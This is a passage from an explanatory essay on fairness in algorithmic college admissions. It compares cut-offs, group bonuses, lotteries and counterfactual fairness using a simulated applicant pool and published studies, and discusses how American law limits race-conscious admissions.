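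The simulation is a counterexample to that reasoning. Coaching accounts for roughly half of its score gap, yet target applicants who score 60 are slightly less prepared than comparison applicants with the same score, because luck probably contributed more to the target applicants' scores. Equal grades at equal scores are therefore compatible with a lot of coaching. They do, however, support the simulated college's use of scores, because they imply that a group-blind cut-off is close to the best policy for a college that cares only about results.

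The simulated test is probably more informative than the real one. Real scores alone explained 19% of the variation in first-year grades, while simulated scores explain 64% of the variation in preparation in the comparison group and 55% in the target group. Some of the difference arises because grades are a noisy measure of preparation, and because scores vary less among students whom colleges have already selected on scores. If the real test is still less informative after accounting for both, the simulation exaggerates what a college would lose by ignoring scores.

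First-year grades at elite colleges are also a different outcome from graduation. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth describes her 2020 study, in which high school grades predicted graduation better and more consistently than ACT scores. The study followed a general population of high school students, before any college had selected them. The simulated college chooses from a wide range of applicants, so this evidence may be more relevant to it than Ivy League results.

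Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, followed people further by linking admissions data from several colleges to income tax records. According to the 2025 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who gets into the best colleges and why?* (2025), test scores strongly predict success after college, but the three factors that favour children from rich families in admissions are unrelated or negatively related to it. These are preferences for alumni children, preferences for recruited athletes, and higher ratings for non-academic achievements. The seats for alumni children in the pool of 300, which reduce both the number of graduates and diversity, are therefore fairly realistic.

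In the same abstract, Chetty and colleagues estimate the effects of admission by comparing waitlisted applicants whose admission depended largely on chance. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public college raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50% and nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school. The simulation counts only degrees, so a rejected applicant who graduates elsewhere seems to have lost nothing, even though they may have lost a good deal.

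Several colleges have acted on their own evidence about scores. In June 2026 Columbia became the last Ivy League university to restore its test requirement, after a faculty review found that scores were a useful indicator of success (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*). Some University of California professors want the SAT back because they think students are arriving unprepared (Zinshteyn, 2026, *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*). A review like Columbia's is evidence that scores predict results, but not that requiring them leads colleges to admit better classes. Columbia's new rule begins with the 2027–28 applicants, so no before-and-after comparison is possible yet.

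### Cut-offs and bonuses on real applicants

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains how a college could draw its own Pareto frontier. An algorithm predicts every applicant's college grades, and the college then calculates how the average changes as it admits more students from one group.

*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) applies this approach to a sought-after engineering degree in Chile. Its causal diagram has an arrow from family background to test scores to account for paid training. The researchers had the scores of about 3,500 people who listed the degree as a preference in 2017, and first-year grades for about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014.

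The researchers compared two ways to admit more disadvantaged applicants. One changed the weights on school grades and tests for everyone, and the other gave one group bonus points, equivalent to a group-specific cut-off. The bonuses worked better for income and school type, cutting the gap in admission rates almost to zero with little loss in expected grades. When they gave heavy weight to equal admission rates, the best bonus was 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes and 35 for those from public schools. For comparison, the top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733.

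The researchers also tested a "repair" method that adjusts scores so that people with the same rank in their own groups get the same score. It admitted the same applicants as the bonus that equalised admission rates. This policy is also counterfactually fair if people would keep their rank on every test if their group changed. It is an example from real data of the exception in which counterfactual fairness allows cut-offs.

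The predictions are least reliable for applicants who benefit from a bonus. Many of them scored below the school's usual admission level, so predicting their grades required extending a straight line fitted to stronger students. If grades fall faster than that line at lower scores, the loss would be larger than estimated.

*The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) studies the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which couldn't use group-specific cut-offs because state law barred it from considering race. After protests in 2006 over low Black enrolment, UCLA changed how it read applications, and the admission rate for applicants with high SAT scores and less educated parents fell from 76% to 67%. Zitzewitz estimates that the new process sacrificed four to five times as much as moving seats between groups would have, measured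 by the weight UCLA had previously given to scores, grades and disadvantage.

Zitzewitz also simulated stricter alternatives using the real applicants:

| | No racial preference | Direct preference by race | Race-blind preference for applicants likely to be Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of admits | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Hispanic and Native American share | 13.4% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| Average SAT score, out of 2400 | 2011 | 2003 | 1867 |

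By this comparison, the loss under the race-blind method is about 16 times as large as under the other policy, but the race-blind method also admits many more Hispanic students. Adjusting for who would enrol makes the comparison fairer, because the Hispanic shares are then almost equal at about 18%. With that adjustment, the race-blind method lowers SAT scores about six times as much and the overall index about nine times as much. As in the pool of 300, the loss comes from admitting weaker applicants over stronger ones from the same group.

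Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied the opposite change, removing race from an algorithm that had used it. They had 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a model on three years of admissions decisions, used it to rank the fourth year's applicants, and examined the top fifth:

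| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 53% | 20% |
| Average test percentile, among those who submitted scores | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Actually admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% |

The increase in test percentile is roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. This resembles the simulated frontier, where dropping the diversity bonus halves the number of target students and produces about 3% more graduates. However, the model predicts whether the university would admit someone, not how well they would do there. University staff also make the final decisions, using essays and references that the algorithm doesn't consider, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The ranking mainly affects which applications they read first.

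Lee and colleagues then retrained the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data. Only 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, and this fell to 5% when the model did not use race. Since the top group holds 20% of applicants, more than half of its places depended partly on chance. Selection is already something like a lottery for applicants near the cut-off, but not for weak applicants, and counterfactual fairness would put both in the same lottery.

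### When some applicants never take the test

Everyone in the simulation has a test score, but Garg and colleagues calculate from California data that students from the poorest two-fifths of families are only 38% as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two-fifths. If a college checks a fairness definition only among its applicants, the check leaves out people who couldn't apply.

Garg and colleagues built a model to find out when dropping the test would help. Unlike the groups in the simulation, the two groups in this model have the same distribution of skill, but the college sees skill only through noisy signals such as grades and test scores. It gives each signal a weight of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of that signal's noise for the applicant's group. When one group's signals are noisier, the college's estimates for that group stay closer to the average, so fewer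 of its members clear a high cut-off, even though the groups are equally skilled.

The researchers set the noise levels using students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They treated college grades after the first year as true skill and divided students by how well off their high schools were. Class rank was noisier for the less privileged group (σ = 2.65, against 2.00), while the test was slightly less noisy for that group (3.11, against 3.30). If information is measured by adding up the 1/σ² weights, the college has 57% as much information about a less privileged applicant as about a privileged one without the test, and 72% as much with it.

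The simulation had 10,000 applicants for 1,000 seats. Everyone in the privileged group could take the test, but only 40% of the other group did. In one version that 40% was random, and in the other, students decided for themselves whether their chances justified the cost.

| Other information | Less privileged test takers | Average later grades, with test → without | Less privileged share, with test → without |
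|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | random | 3.38 → 3.33 | 24% → 36% |
| Class rank | self-selected | 3.42 → 3.33 | 41% → 36% |
| First-year college grades | random | 3.66 → 3.74 | 29% → 52% |
| First-year college grades | self-selected | 3.76 → 3.74 | 52.5% → 52.4% |

Dropping the test can therefore improve both measures or worsen both. It helps most when the college has other reliable information and the test keeps out strong students at random. The barrier does much less harm when the strongest students manage to take the test anyway. Almost all of the Texas applicants had scores, so the barriers here are artificial and the results don't establish what Texas or any other university should do.

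### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated college admits half or a quarter of its applicants, while the university that Lee and colleagues studied accepted about 5%. If the simulated college also admitted 5%, ranking applicants by score would fill the class with people who have over a 90% chance of graduating, compared with an average of 62% under a lottery. A lottery would therefore lower the graduation rate far more at such a selective college than it does in the published simulation.

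Real colleges also have several measures of each applicant. With better information, a college loses more graduates by using a lottery, but it may not need one to be counterfactually fair. If the simulated committee could see preparation directly, the best half of the 2022 pool would include about 41,800 graduates instead of 39,300, while a lottery would still produce 30,800. But preparation cut-offs of 1 for the comparison group and 0 for the target group would be counterfactually fair, because changing group in the equations shifts everyone's preparation by exactly 1. These cut-offs would admit half of each group and produce about 41,100 graduates. Real measures are unlikely to shift so uniformly, but a college with good information might come close to this result.

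There is some evidence from Danish universities that broader assessment helps. Applicants there can ask for a human assessment as well as the usual ranking by school grades. Students admitted through human assessment had lower grades but higher graduation rates than those admitted by ranking, according to *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024). They were also older and had chosen this route, so the assessment may not be the only reason more of them graduated.

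Every simulated applicant who receives an offer accepts it. This is nearly true of the Chilean engineering degree, where 95% enrolled, but not of UCLA. When Zitzewitz adjusted for enrolment, the average SAT score with no racial preference fell from 2011 points to 1935, presumably because many of the strongest applicants went elsewhere. An offer to a top scorer is then worth less than it appears, which reduces the advantage of ranking by score.

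Peer effects could make diversity more valuable than the simulation assumes. If a diverse class helps students graduate, the college should admit more target students than it would based on λ alone. The lottery would still be a worse policy, because admitting the top-scoring half of each group produces the same mixture of students and many more graduates. If well-prepared classmates also help students graduate, the lottery would compare even less favorably.

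The simulated pool also stays the same whatever rule the college adopts, whereas real applicants respond to the rule. When Columbia made scores optional, the median SAT score it received rose from 1505 in 2019 to 1540 in 2023, since people mostly submit scores that help them. Some applicants misjudge whether their scores will help. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine found that high-achieving applicants whose parents hadn't been to college could make their chances of admission 2.4 times as high by reporting their scores.

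A lottery would probably change the applicant pool more than any other rule. Weak applicants would have the same chance as strong ones, so more of them would apply, and the admitted class would be less prepared than the one in the simulated lottery. Families would have no reason to pay for coaching or retakes, which would save them money without making anyone less ready for college. Students might also work less hard at school and so be less prepared.

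## Choosing between fairness constraints and weighing outcomes

Better evidence about real applicants would help a college predict the effects of each admissions rule. The college would still have to decide what to do when a definition of fairness it finds convincing leads to fewer graduates and a less diverse class. Some researchers would drop the definition and choose between policies by their results. Others think a fair procedure can be worth the loss, and still others would keep the causal measures only to find the source of a disparity.

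### Choosing a policy by its results

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that designing an admissions algorithm is much like designing any other public policy. The college should state its goals, estimate how well each feasible policy would meet them, and choose a policy from the Pareto frontier. Often nobody can calculate the frontier, but the researchers expect that even an informal discussion of the trade-offs would help a college avoid clearly bad policies.

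They also want to keep prediction separate from policy. A college that wants more target students should estimate every applicant's chance of graduating as accurately as it can, and then lower the target group's cut-off. If it builds the preference into the estimates instead, the committee no longer knows how many graduates it is giving up.

A practical advantage of formal definitions is that software can check any algorithm against them, and even adjust the algorithm until it passes, with little knowledge of the setting. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that people who rely on such software never see the better policies that the constraint rules out. Legislators have also taken an interest in these definitions. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required algorithms that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups.

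Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, worked out the outcome-based approach for a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that might offer its clients rides to court. Clients who miss a court date risk arrest and jail. Suppose the office has $80,000 and buys the rides that produce the most extra appearances per dollar. By the researchers' estimate, it would spend $7.40 per white client but only $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse. An office that dislikes this gap can choose the policy that maximises

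E[r] − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|,

where r is the value of the result for one client (for example, 1 for appearing in court and 0 for not appearing). Each λ_g sets how much the office would sacrifice to bring that group's spending closer to the average. A linear program finds the best policy, as in the college simulations. The office never has to equalise spending exactly, and it can see how many appearances each step towards equality would cost.

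### Asking the public how to weigh the goals

Someone has to choose λ, and in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) put a similar choice to a sample of 144 Americans that matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. They described an imaginary city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. In the researchers' simulation of such a city, spending $10,000 on rides to court gets 730 more people there if the rides go where they raise attendance the most, and about 30% of the rides then go to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides lowers the increase to 710 people.

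Only 19% of respondents chose the policy that got the most people to court. The most common choice was an equal split, and the average response gave 55% of rides to Black residents. In a similar survey of 136 people for the 2021 paper, Democrats and Republicans both chose about 50% on average, but members of each party disagreed widely.

*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar preference in a larger survey about online advertising for a food assistance programme in California. Advertising in languages other than English costs more, so a campaign that buys the most enrolments per dollar enrols disproportionately few Spanish speakers. The 1,532 Americans surveyed generally preferred fewer total enrolments if more Spanish speakers enrolled.

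These surveys are good evidence that many people don't want to maximise a single total, but they are less useful for setting λ. With 144 respondents, the true figure behind the 19% could easily be 13% or 25%. None of the surveys was about college places, and someone who is happy to split court rides equally might object to different cut-offs for different applicants. In addition, the most popular answer in the 2023 survey was demographic parity, one of the formal rules the researchers want to move away from. Still, respondents chose it after hearing that it involved a small loss.

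People's answers may also depend on how a researcher asks the question. Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, reports that the public judges these matters intuitively, without working through explicit trade-offs, and that how the information is presented probably affects the judgement. Comerford (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, reports that some respondents to health surveys "level down", making the better-off worse off even when nobody else gains. A college can't use such an answer to choose a point on its frontier, because the respondent doesn't accept that more of each goal is always better.

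### Whose weights, which outcome and what evidence

It is also unclear whom a college should ask. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call identifying the stakeholders a difficult problem with no general solution. Students, rejected applicants and taxpayers would probably give different answers. In the pool of 300, the college switches from admitting 30 target students to admitting 100 as λ passes 0.4, so if the public's average answer were near 0.4, survey error could change who gets in.

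The choice of outcome can matter as much as the weights. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses, it underestimated the risk for everyone, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. The researchers could measure this error only because their survey data also included blood tests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a similar problem in the care programme with room for 2% of patients. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs, so choosing patients by cost overlooked some of those with the greatest need. A college similarly has to choose between counting its own graduates and counting the graduations that admission causes.

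Biased estimates are harder to notice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a college that has admitted students only from certain high schools. It has no results for students from other schools, so it may underestimate how well the best of them would do.

The pool of 300 has the same problem, because the past committee rejected all 70 low-scoring target applicants. Suppose a committee with λ = ½ guesses that 20% of them would graduate, when the true figure is 40%. It would value each of them at 0.7 instead of 0.9. Because 0.7 is below the 0.8 for a high-scoring comparison applicant, the committee would admit 30 target applicants instead of 100 and wrongly believe that it had followed its own values.

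Switching to a causal constraint wouldn't solve this, because equalized odds and predictive parity need the same estimates. Demographic parity needs no predictions, which is an advantage when the records are poor.

An experiment could improve the estimates. In simulations based on the public defender's clients, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared a standard randomised trial with adaptive experiments, which assign people more and more often to whatever seems to be working. The two best adaptive methods led to smaller losses during the experiment and produced better policies. A college would have to wait years to see who graduates. When outcomes are slow to arrive, the researchers suggest using an earlier result instead, and a college might use first-year grades.

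### When the complaint is about the procedure

The outcome-based view offers no easy answer to a rejected applicant who objects to how the college decided. The pool includes 30 low-scoring target applicants who would have scored high with the other group's upbringing. If the college admits only high scorers, each of them can say they lost a place because of their group membership. Pointing out that the class will have 120 graduates instead of the lottery's 90 doesn't answer that complaint. On the procedural view, a college may not gain graduates by treating someone this way, much as a court may not convict an innocent person to deter crime.

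Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between treating a fairness constraint as an end in itself and treating it as a means to good results, and consider both positions defensible in principle. For someone who treats the constraint as an end, the dominance results show only what must be given up to satisfy it. But the results are a serious problem for a committee member who supports counterfactual fairness as a way to help the target group.

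Dominance also doesn't mean that every applicant would prefer the other policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues define it by the preferences of decision makers, who in this example care about two totals. In the pool of 300, a policy with 60 target students and 108 expected graduates beats the lottery on both totals, but it lowers many applicants' chances:

| Applicants | Number | Chance under the lottery | Chance under the dominating policy |
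|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, high score | 120 | 50% | 75% |
| Comparison, low score | 80 | 50% | 0% |
| Target, high score | 30 | 50% | 100% |
| Target, low score | 70 | 50% | 43% |

Exactly half of the 300 applicants are better off with the lottery. They include the 30 target applicants whose upbringing kept them from a high score, and these 30 have the strongest complaint against the plain cut-off.

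The procedural view still needs an argument for a particular procedure. A lottery ignores preparation that applicants may have worked hard for, which many people would also consider unfair. The best equalized-odds rule admits some low scorers over high scorers from the same group, and it is hard to think of a principle that would justify this to a rejected high scorer. Corbett-Davies and colleagues criticize researchers for often not explaining the ethical basis of their definitions, and that criticism seems reasonable for rules like this one.

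Blinding is easier to defend, even when it does harm. In the American health survey data, a diabetes model that ignores race would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients without a screening they could expect to benefit from, and would screen about 9% of White patients unnecessarily. A doctor might still refuse to use race, on the grounds that race-based medical decisions encourage people to believe in inherent racial differences. A doctor might also worry about losing patients' trust, but this is an argument about outcomes, and it needs evidence that the gain in trust outweighs the missed screenings.

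Fixed constraints can also make a college more accountable, because outsiders can check a fixed rule more easily. A college that weighs outcomes could admit 30 target students, or 100, and justify either number afterwards by naming a suitable λ. It could partly address this objection by publishing its λ before it sees the applications.

### Using causal measures to find the source of a disparity

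A college can calculate causal measures without requiring its policy to satisfy them. In the simulation, equal coaching would close nearly half of the gap in admission rates. A college that found the same might keep its cut-off unchanged and either pay for coaching or look for a test on which coaching matters less.

In later work, Plečko and Bareinboim measure how much accuracy a predictor loses when they remove the influence of group membership along one causal route. They divide the reduction in the gap between groups by the increase in prediction error, which lets an analyst compare routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the coaching route narrows the gap by 10 points and raises the error by 1%, while removing the preparation route narrows it by 10 points and raises the error by 5%. The ratios are 10 and 2, so the analyst would lose less accuracy by starting with coaching.

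The ratio doesn't show whether a route is fair, since removing an objectionable route might reduce accuracy a lot and removing a reasonable one might reduce it only a little. It also measures prediction errors across all applicants, but a college with limited seats loses graduates only when better predictions would have changed whom it admits. The college could therefore lose many graduates even if accuracy falls only slightly.

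### Comparing the college with no college

Enouen and colleagues begin by asking how unequal the groups would be without the decision. They use data from a Chinese blood bank that sent text-message invitations to some of its 60,000 potential donors. When recipients were chosen at random, the average outcome for one sex was 63% of the other's. An American rule of thumb treats ratios below 80% as possible discrimination, but random selection can't have favoured either sex. When a neural network chose the recipients, the ratio was 62%, so nearly all of the disparity was there without the network.

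The network invited one sex more often than the other. The researchers traced part of this difference to the way the network combined sex with body weight. Removing that part raised the ratio of the two invitation rates from 92% to 99% and did not change the estimated economic benefit.

To compare a policy with a baseline, Enouen and colleagues propose a score called "no worse off":

NWO = min(ratio under the policy ÷ ratio under the baseline, 100%)

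Each ratio is the lower group's success rate divided by the higher group's. A policy scores 100% if the groups are at least as equal as they were under the baseline, and it gets no extra credit for greater equality. When the baseline is a college that admits nobody, this is the criterion that many efficient policies reportedly satisfy.

It isn't clear whose success rates the score should compare. The published formula uses people who receive the favourable decision, but a college that admits nobody has no such people. The plot of the admissions example uses rejected applicants, and the text refers to each group's graduation rate.

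The last two versions can be tested on the pool of 300 applicants. If the college admitted nobody, 54% of the comparison group and 42% of the target group would graduate elsewhere, so the target group's rate would be 78% of the comparison group's. The table adds a deliberately biased rule to the four earlier ones. This rule admits all 120 high-scoring comparison applicants and 15 low-scoring ones, but only 15 of the 30 high-scoring target applicants.

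| Rule | Score using rejected applicants | Score using whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 100% | 96% |
| Equal rates | 100% | 100% |
| Best equalized-odds rule | 91% | 100% |
| Lottery | 100% | 100% |
| Biased rule | 100% | 92% |

The claim about efficient policies is correct for both versions of the measure. Frontier policies with 30 to 51 target students get a perfect score when the comparison uses rejected applicants, and those with 42 or more get one when it uses whole groups. But the lottery also gets a perfect score under both, so the measure doesn't rule out dominated policies.

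The biased rule is a bigger problem because it favours the comparison group at both score levels, yet gets 100% in the version that uses rejected applicants. Because the college turned away 15 strong target applicants, 37% of the target group's rejected applicants graduate elsewhere, compared with 30% of the comparison group's. The ratio is 81%, slightly above the baseline's 78%, and the score does not depend on which group is ahead or why. The whole-group version detects the bias, but in this pool it depends only on how many seats each group gets, because admission raises every applicant's chance of graduating by the same 10 points.

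Enouen and colleagues themselves warn that the score depends on the choice of population and on what counts as "worse off", and that it guarantees nothing to individuals. The score helps separate the inequality a college adds from the inequality that already existed, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a policy is fair.

### What American law allows

Most of the efficient policies in the simulation use a different cut-off for each group. If the groups are races, American colleges can't use these policies, because *SFFA v. Harvard* bars them from explicitly considering race. Under that ruling, a college that knows only applicants' race and score must give everyone with the same score the same chance of admission.

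This changes which policies are efficient. The pool of 300 has 150 high scorers and 150 low scorers, so a group-blind college that admits high scorers with probability h has to admit low scorers with probability 1 − h to fill its seats. It admits 70 − 40h target students and can expect 60 + 60h graduates:

| Chance for high scorers (h) | Target students | Graduates, group-blind | Most graduates possible with group-specific cut-offs |
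|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| 75% | 40 | 105 | 116 |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 112 |

Each additional target student now means 1.5 fewer graduates, instead of 0.4 fewer. The last row shows the lottery. Group-specific cut-offs dominate it, but no group-blind policy does, so in this pool a college that obeys the law can't reject counterfactual fairness as inefficient. It can still reject the lottery for producing too few graduates.

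In the full simulation, which has many more scores, some group-blind policies do beat the lottery. By a rough calculation, a college admitting everyone who scores between about 48 and 66 would take about half of each group and produce more graduates than the lottery. It would also reject the strongest applicants, because few of them belong to the target group. No college is likely to do this, but Zitzewitz's estimates for UCLA also suggest that race-blind methods of increasing diversity can require a tradeoff several times as large as direct preferences do.

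The ruling also excludes many of the policies based on fairness definitions. The equal-rates rule and the best equalized-odds rule give applicants with the same score different chances depending on their group. Of the four original rules for the small pool, only the plain cut-off and the lottery are group-blind.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that colleges may still consider economic and geographic diversity. If the target group is applicants from poor families, for example, a college can set a lower cut-off for them and again reach the original frontier.

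Under disparate impact law, a rule can be illegal because of its results, even if it never mentions race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement severely limited Black employees' chances and had little to do with job performance, so it was illegal whatever the employer's motive. It would have been legal if it had been necessary for the job.

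By that standard, the college would need to justify the single cut-off of 56, because it admits target applicants at about half the comparison group's rate. The college could say that scores predict graduation. A critic could answer that part of the gap comes from coaching, and they would then be arguing about causal routes.

Such a challenge to a real college has become less likely. The main disparate impact statutes cover areas such as employment and housing. For colleges, the standard has come mostly from federal regulations for institutions that receive public money. In 2001, the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* stopped private individuals from suing under those regulations. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate impact enforcement a low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on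 racial discrimination by recipients of its funding. Neither step repealed the employment and housing statutes, and some states, including California and Illinois, have broader disparate impact laws.
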